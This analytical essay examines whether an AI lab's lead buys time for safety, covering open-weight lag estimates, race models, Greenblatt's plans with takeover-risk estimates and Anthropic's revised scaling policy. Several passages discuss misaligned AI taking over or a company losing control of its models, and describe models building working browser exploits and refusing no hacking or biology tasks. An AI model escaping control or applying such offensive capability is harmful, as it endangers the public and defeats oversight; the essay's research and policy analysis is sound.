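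In Epoch AI's headline estimate, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, meaning that the closed model was not clearly better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

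The average gap in points was 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This gap should not be converted to time at a fixed rate of two points a month. Epoch AI notes that 8 points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The measured lag is shorter than that mainly because the frontier advances in steps. GPT-5 came out in August but remained the frontier until November, so the lag of an open model that narrowly beats it is counted from November.

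The pace also varies. OpenAI gained about one point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and about two and a half a month from GPT-5.5 to Astra. A 5-point lead could therefore equal anywhere from two to five months, a wide range for judging whether a lab had time to do anything useful with it.

### The gaps between leading labs

The leading American labs' public models have mostly been close in capability. The table gives ECI scores for a strong public model from each lab in spring and autumn 2026.

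| Lab | Spring 2026 | Score | October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | – | – |

In spring the four labs scored within about 3 points of one another, which was less than the margin of error on each score, so a lab's staff could not have known from the scores whether their lab led. In October Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place, with Google 3 points behind.

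Google's lag can also be measured directly. Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on about 1 September. Google put Argon on general sale about six weeks later, on 13 October, and its partners had the model two weeks before that.

Six weeks earlier, in early September, Google's newest public model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line. It scored 157, 12 points below Astra. Mantell and Stewart describe Argon as Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. Either Google improved extraordinarily fast between the two releases or, more plausibly, it already had a much better model in development in early September. A rival that relied on public scores at that time would have badly overestimated its lead over Google.

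Anthropic has since pulled ahead among public models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was 5 points above the best score in October. On a different index, it still led all public models on 3 December. A single release can therefore open a clear lead, and such a lead can last for at least weeks.

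### How far behind open-weight models are

Closed labs can jointly control who uses a capability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it, so how far open-weight models lag behind limits how long that control can last.

| Measure | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
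| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

AISI based its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had in February. In the second, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI put more weight on the short tasks because it had many more of them. It also could not tell whether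 GLM-5.2 stalled in the long attack because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Three months later, open models had not made that jump. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

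General benchmarks give a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open model's weights became public with the date a public closed model first reached its score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

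These estimates differ for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the models. One is the date on which the lag is measured. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, then drops. Raschka's figure for Kimi, for example, grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed. AISI compared release dates, so it measured each model's lag when it was smallest, while Epoch AI's general estimate averages the lag over every day in the period.

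The six-month and three-month figures come from different tests and also describe different models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch AI made its October estimate for hacking. The closed labs also seem to have widened their lead in hacking in April. A general index averages that jump with progress in other fields, where open models have kept up better.

Public benchmarks probably overstate open models' capabilities. Epoch AI cites evidence that these models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* noted that Kimi K2.5 did worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, than models released many months earlier. The commenter added that METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, placed Moonshot's November 2025 Kimi K2 model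 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On such measures, the lag is closer to nine or ten months than to three.

Two other estimates fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking ability by how long each task takes a human expert. Over 291 tasks, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. There is less evidence on biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in either field.

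AISI also estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker on a small budget can afford many more attempts with an open model, so for that attacker the practical lag may be shorter than the measured one.

Open models can also gain dangerous abilities before they match the frontier. In a controlled test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the patches and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, which Mythos Preview could do in April, but it may be enough to harm people who have not yet updated.

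The first closed lab to reach a capability may be the only one with it for just weeks, while closed labs as a group have it for roughly three to ten months before open-weight models do. For most of that time, public access depends on the most permissive closed lab, regardless of which lab was first.

### Two labs, one discovery

Twice in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately reached a major result. One result concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the solver must set each of n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, and each clause involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods lower the exponent, but according to the hypothesis no algorithm can do better than 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero. Refuting it required an algorithm that takes only 2^(o(n)) steps,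 with an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

Computer scientists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis for about 25 years when OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, with a proof that a computer had checked, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI published first, but it is unclear which lab's model made its discovery first, because OpenAI's model must also have found its proof some time before the release.

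The other case bears more directly on safety. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in identical statements, that tests of unreleased models "in recent months" had led each company's researchers, working apart, to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they existed before either lab noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

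Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found encryption flaws, but they named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or exact timelines, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which lab was first, by how much, or whether both found the same weaknesses. The two efforts were also not wholly isolated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had published an attack that a researcher developed with Mythos Preview against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anyone who read it had good reason to try their own models on cryptography.

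If only one lab had found such weaknesses, it would have had to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and how long to wait, a clear example of a decision that falls to the first lab. With two labs, either could have undermined the other lab's decision by publishing. The two labs also wrote in their joint text that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a reason to expect a third.

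Historians and sociologists of science have long studied coincidences like these. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern and that discovery by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. Once a field has the necessary knowledge and enough people are working on the same problem, somebody will solve it soon. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

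Chance could account for much of this pattern. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each reach blindfold for one of 1,000 apples. The expected number of apples that exactly k people reach for is about

1,000 × e⁻¹ ÷ k!

which gives 184 apples with two hands on them and 61 with three, close to Merton's figures. On this view, coincidences show only that there are many capable searchers and plenty of ripe fruit. In AI there are few searchers, but they don't choose at random. Anthropic and OpenAI hire from the same pool, read the same papers, buy similar chips and try their models on the same famous problems, all of which makes coincidence more likely.

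Merton also thought that the record understates how common multiples are, because people often abandon a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. AI labs have less reason to stop. A mathematician gains little from proving a theorem that someone else has already proved, but a lab whose rival has a better model still needs one of its own to sell.

In Merton's examples, though, only about a fifth of the discoveries fell within a year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. Even when a discovery is inevitable, others may need years longer to make it, and the first discoverer then has a long time to decide what to do with it. A selection effect can also make labs seem closer together than they are, because people notice two refutations in one month, while an ability that only one lab has may go unnoticed in an unreleased model.

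### The case for longer leads

Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a real lead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. On the earlier trend, a model with that skill would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

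Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is measured against where the frontier would have been at its old pace. OpenAI had sped up as well, so it could have been less than seven months behind. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, roughly matching it on AISI's tests and scoring 3 points lower on Epoch AI's hacking index. OpenAI may have trailed by more in exploitation, since both measures mix exploitation with other skills, but it was not half a year behind in hacking as a whole.

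The estimate fits open-weight developers better. They had kept roughly to the old pace, and in October, six months after Mythos Preview, their best model was still 5 points behind it. Anthropic's jump created a long gap for attackers who could use only open weights, though the public release of GPT-5.5 made that gap less useful to defenders.

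## Whether a lead buys time for caution: models of technology races

A lab months ahead of its rivals can pause improvements to its best model, work on safety, and still be first, while a lab in a close race would fall behind. This is the main argument for premise 3, that a careful lab's lead has safety value of its own. It assumes that the lab moves quickly to build a lead and later uses that lead to move slowly. The argument works only if each month of lead can improve safety by a useful amount and the lab does use the time for safety.

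### A careful company with months to spare

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined a company whose competitors would need months to match its systems. It could therefore put its money, its best staff and its AI systems, which by then might work like top scientists, into safety research, and publish any safety measures it found for everyone to use. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky wrote that an invented company called Magma should keep checking whether its attempts to make its AI safe are working. He wrote that it should also look for weaknesses that an AI could exploit, including security holes and ways to manipulate people.

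When a reader proposed a set of precautions, Karnofsky called them reasonable but expensive, and feared that companies might skip them if competition was intense and the risks weren't obvious. Another reader objected that every company would see itself as the careful one and use that to justify more work on capabilities, and that the leader might not know when to stop. Karnofsky shared the concern, but replied that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to choose a reasonable moment to stop, and that safety standards and other preparation would make a pause more likely. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists careful AI projects among four kinds of helpful work, but says that many of its readers probably think such projects do more harm than good.

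In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described five levels of effort, sorted by how much time people could spend on safety.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
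| D | A small team inside a company | Little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI systems at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives the estimate for Plan D as about 45%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they do not separate the effect of having more time from other differences between the plans. A company in Plan D might have the same lead as a company in Plan C but refuse to use it for caution, so part of the difference in risk comes from how willing the company is to use its lead that way.

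Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote a rough roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. Larsen also co-wrote AI 2040, whose six authors want to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Plan C roadmap is for a company that has to manage without such a long delay.

Greenblatt and Larsen assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. In their plan, the company keeps improving its AI systems until they could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust them. It then stops improving them, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hands the work over. It saves the rest of the lead because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely. They would pause this late because more capable systems can do more safety research per month,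 but the company may lose control of its AI before it pauses. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan.

### A simple race with a known leader

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into mathematics. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
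2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

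Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the leader and the runner-up. It plays the part of a lead, although it is not in months. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to compete when

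s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Otherwise it chooses s = Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

For example, let Δ be 0.2 and e be 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of about 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader took any more precautions, the runner-up would overtake it.

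| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A bigger lead never makes this race more dangerous and usually makes it safer, which supports premise 3. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a lab could get the same benefit without pulling ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

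### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. For two teams with e = 1 and a maximum capability of 4, the paper's formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if both capabilities are public.

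A team that knows neither side's capability expects to win half the time. It keeps its precautions, because cutting them would improve its odds only a little and the added risk if it won would outweigh that gain. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if that capability is below 2. Since the more capable team wins, there is danger only when both are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. When both capabilities are public, there is danger whenever the teams are less than 1 point apart, which happens 44% of the time. This is more often because two strong teams that would have been careful without the information race when they learn they are close.

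The comparison between private and public information can reverse if enmity is low and teams gain a lot by taking risks. It also depends on the rule that the highest score wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes that rule and lets luck affect who wins. In its model, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads nearly settle the race. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm from rivals that learn they are close.

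Small leads have not decided the commercial race in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed close for most of 2026, and neither drove the other out of the market. Under these conditions, better information about who leads probably reduces risk. Some people expect one lab to automate AI research and gain a permanent lead. In that much more decisive race, the same information could be dangerous.

### Laggards that gamble

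In the simple race, a runner-up that is far enough behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes a race in which the runner-up may gamble instead. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after every round. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the top level can deploy the technology safely.

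A state one level behind may have only a version of the technology that it barely understands. In one numerical example, deploying this version carries an 11% risk of disaster, while catching up first would let the state deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk. The laggard takes the larger risk now if it hates losing and its crude version has a decent chance of winning. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this situation, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

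When enmity is only moderate or the laggard's version is too weak to win, the laggard waits instead, and a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. A longer lead can therefore increase the risk at one stage and reduce it at another, depending on whether the rival still has something worth gambling on. This model fits a contest between the United States and China better than one between two American companies, but Mowshowitz's observation that people push harder when they are behind describes a milder version of the same effect among companies.

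Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology a little safer can persuade states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, which is a problem for Karnofsky's hope that the leader would publish its safety measures. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Just above that level, it can make sense for the laggard to hold back. A small improvement that brought the risk just under 17% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, although large enough improvements make it safer.

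A leader can also trade part of its lead for restraint by a rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without anyone enforcing it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is the right size.

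### Waiting to release

A lab can also use its lead to delay releasing a model it has already built. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models firms that can improve their products by developing them for longer but gain an advantage by releasing first. In the model, the public bears part of the harm from a premature release. Because each firm fears that a competitor will release first, they all release earlier than would be best for society.

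No firm in this equilibrium has a lead. A firm four months ahead could wait almost four months and still be first, so a lead should reduce the pressure to release early. The firm would still have some incentive to release too early, because it would bear only part of the resulting harm.

Governments could correct release timing by setting a minimum quality standard, even without a careful firm in the lead. A compulsory waiting period would backfire because firms would settle for inferior models in order to announce first, and then wait. Voluntary safety commitments can work if rivals can observe and believe them. A tax on the harm would help only partly.

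Landolt and colleagues modelled another kind of delay, a head start for defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker can also study a shipped fix to work out what the flaw was.

An example with invented numbers shows why the order of access matters. Suppose that shipping a fix takes one round, and that every other step has a 25% chance of success per round with an old model and 50% with a new one. The average times, ignoring attackers who study shipped fixes, are:

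| Who has the new model | Defender ships a fix | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Both | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Only the defender | 7 rounds | 8 rounds |

The defender finishes first only with exclusive access to the model. If the lab withholds it from everyone or gives it to everyone, the attacker stays ahead. Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate realistic values for their own game. Across the whole range of estimates, giving defenders early access was the best choice for both the defenders and the lab. Estimates from language models are weak evidence about real attacks, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete regardless of the estimates. A rival's release would end the defenders' head start, so the head start can last no longer than the lab's lead.

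### When the assumptions fail

The leader in the simple race knows exactly how far ahead it is, but real labs cannot see each other's internal models and may misjudge the gap. Underestimating a lead has different effects from overestimating it. In the earlier example, where Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, a leader that believes its advantage is only 0.1 cuts its safety level to 0.2. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that overestimating a rival can lead a competitor to invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

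If the leader instead believes its advantage is 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A runner-up that knows the truth can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. The overconfident leader loses the race but makes it safer, because its caution allows its rival to be more cautious. This holds only if the rival fears a disaster as much as the leader does, since a reckless rival might win with no precautions.

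Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one unit of precaution always reduces capability by one unit. In practice, this trade-off varies. If the first few weeks of testing catch the worst problems, a short lead is more useful than the formula implies. If a safety method is useless until researchers finish it, a lead too short to finish it doesn't help.

The value of a lead for safety will also change as AI speeds up research. If AI makes all research three times as fast, for the leader and its rivals alike, a four-month lead lasts only about six weeks, but the leader can do as much safety research in that time as it could have done before in four months. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the leader can do less safety research during its lead. That could easily happen, because some safety research is conceptual and hard to check, and Greenblatt and Larsen consider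 the possibility that AI will be comparatively bad at it. Faster research also does little to speed up steps that depend on other people, such as users installing a fix.

Real rivals learn from the leader, unlike those in the simple race, and this makes a lead shorter and harder to build. Suppose a lab works faster to gain four months on its rivals, who then learn enough from its releases to move two months faster. The lab has gained only two months that it can use for caution, and everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner.

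Rivals can also learn from one another. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) presents a model in which labs care about their position relative to their best competitor. A lab far behind has more reason to publish its AI model, because it gains from outside contributions and its work does little to help the leaders. Other trailing labs can then build on that AI model, which may bring them closer to the front.

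But copying also makes a lead last longer when the leader pauses. If a rival gets half its speed from the leader's new work, it slows to half speed when the leader stops, and a four-month lead lasts up to eight months. Greenblatt and Larsen describe an extreme case, in which China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. Slowing down early would then barely reduce American companies' lead. The rival slows less if it already has unused ideas from the leader.

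The argument also holds only if the leader wants to be careful. In the simple race, self-interest is enough to make it careful, because a disaster wipes out the winner's own payoff. A real company may bear only a small part of the harm it causes, while every month of delay costs it revenue. It can use its lead to get further ahead or to release more products. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves expect companies to behave much less reasonably than the pair's roadmap recommends. A lead has no safety value of this kind if the leader won't use it for caution, and it does harm if it keeps a more careful lab from being first. A lab can try to address this doubt by committing itself in advance, as Anthropic has done in writing.

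### One, four and twelve months

If a lab makes no improvements to its models during a pause while its nearest rival continues at its usual pace, its lead shrinks by one month for each month of the pause.

| Lead at the start | After two weeks of safety work | After one year of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 2 weeks ahead | 11 months behind |
| 4 months | About 3½ months ahead | 8 months behind |
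| 12 months | About 11½ months ahead | Level |

For a precaution as short as OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, a lab's willingness to delay matters more than its position in the race. A lab with any of these leads could pause that long without falling behind, and a lab with no lead could do the same if it were willing to finish two weeks behind.

A year of safety work would use up even a twelve-month lead, and the gaps between the top American labs are usually far shorter. A lead makes the most difference for projects that take between a few weeks and a few months, because a leader can finish them and stay ahead, while a lab in a close race cannot.

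A lab can slow down instead of stopping. If it moves a third more slowly than its rival, a four-month lead lasts a year. This helps with precautions that need a lot of time but little effort, such as watching how a small group of customers uses a model. Slowing down does not increase the total amount of work the lab can divert to safety, since a third of its effort for twelve months equals all of its effort for four. A four-month lead would still be too short for a project that needs the whole lab for a year. Such a project would fit Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government secures one to three years, but not Plan C, in which the leading company has nine months at most.

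## Promises to slow down that apply only to a leader

A company that plans to use its lead to be more cautious can say so in advance, so that its staff and critics can hold it to that. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it also gave up a broader promise. It had promised to hold back dangerous models until its safeguards were good enough, unless careless rivals had reached the same level. It now promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

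### What Anthropic dropped, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that made the risk acceptable.

The new policy contains two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. The second, much more demanding list covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, a developer of AI that can automate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the model would not make even a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should be able to make the same argument about insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic campaigns for the second list but does not promise to follow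 it if other companies don't.

Public goals have replaced some of the old requirements. Anthropic does not have to delay a model if it misses one of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the main argument for the change, which is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is weakest for a lab with a long lead, which could pause without losing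 its place, and Anthropic retained its promise to slow down in that case.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other labs and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that risks were low, but passing them was not enough to show that risks were high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Politicians in Washington were also prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

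Holden Karnofsky worked with the testing organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and later advised on Anthropic's as an employee. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core aim. He had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that could become law, and to create agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thought the old policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable target, such as making models resist jailbreaks aimed at biological weapons. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or making a sacrifice almost as large. He did not think Anthropic should do that alone. As long as the policy seemed to require it, though, the company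 was under pressure to argue that its models were still below the threshold.

Karnofsky also thought that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage competitors, some of whom would treat it as an opportunity. He added that the leader in a race is usually the most credible party to propose a draw. This argument for leading does not require the leader to pause alone. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral judge of the argument.

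### Three clauses about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios. Two of them can require it to delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, a term with a special meaning in the policy. The table shows how those two apply in four situations Anthropic could face once it has such a model or is about to.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has promised |
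|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
| At least one is level or close, and careless | No promise to delay |
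| Too little to tell how close or how careful they are | No promise to delay |

Under the third clause, if a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The promise to slow down therefore binds Anthropic when it is far ahead or when every competitor near it is careful. The promise does not cover a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The rest of the policy still applies there, including the first list of safeguards. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain this comparison with rivals in its risk report. If the comparison plays a major role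 in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

Karnofsky described these clauses as a signal of intentions and thought their benefits and downsides were both fairly small.

### Has any model been capable enough?

Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

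Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as at least a doubling of the fastest pace it saw over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Two years of progress would then fit into one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally tripled in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely.

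In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down enough that overall progress stays constant. A lab could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without having a "highly capable" model.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed even an older, lower threshold for AI research, though it was finding this harder to rule out. Anthropic's August risk report shows that even the unreleased Model 2 scored well below what the company expects of a model able to replace its researchers.

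The case that AI progress was accelerating became stronger in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself, but gave no figure for the acceleration. OpenAI's faster gains on Epoch AI's general index are consistent with his account, but they cover only the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra. Anthropic will have to state whether the threshold has been crossed in its next risk report, due by February 2027.

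The definition covers only AI research, so the lead clause would not apply to a lab that was first to reach a dangerous ability in hacking or biology. For this reason, the clause did not cover Mythos Preview, the clearest case in 2026 of a lab facing a decision because it was first.

### Clear evidence that nobody else is close

The promise would apply only if Anthropic had a highly capable model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." Anthropic would have to predict the progress of companies that can hide their best systems, as it hid Model 2 for a time. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic has trouble judging other labs' capabilities, especially those of models still in training or in internal use.

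What Anthropic knew in 2026 suggested that it did not have a clear lead. In its February risk report, it claimed only to be among the leading labs. It later took the public lead with Claude Fable 5.2, but this did not show that it was ahead internally, since unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If "soon" includes the next few months, his statement implies that the condition is rarely met.

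The policy does not define "soon", "clear" or "significant", and the appendix does not require Anthropic to announce that it has a lead. A company in this position has little reason to look for evidence that would oblige it to stop. Independent evaluators working inside several labs could help establish whether one is ahead, if the labs let them share even a rough comparison. Anthropic has started to give such evaluators, including METR, the kind of access its employees have, but evaluators who see only Anthropic cannot tell how far along OpenAI or Google is.

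### How long the delay would last

Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This promise is harder to trigger than to end, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before it has to slow down but can speed up again once it stops believing it has one.

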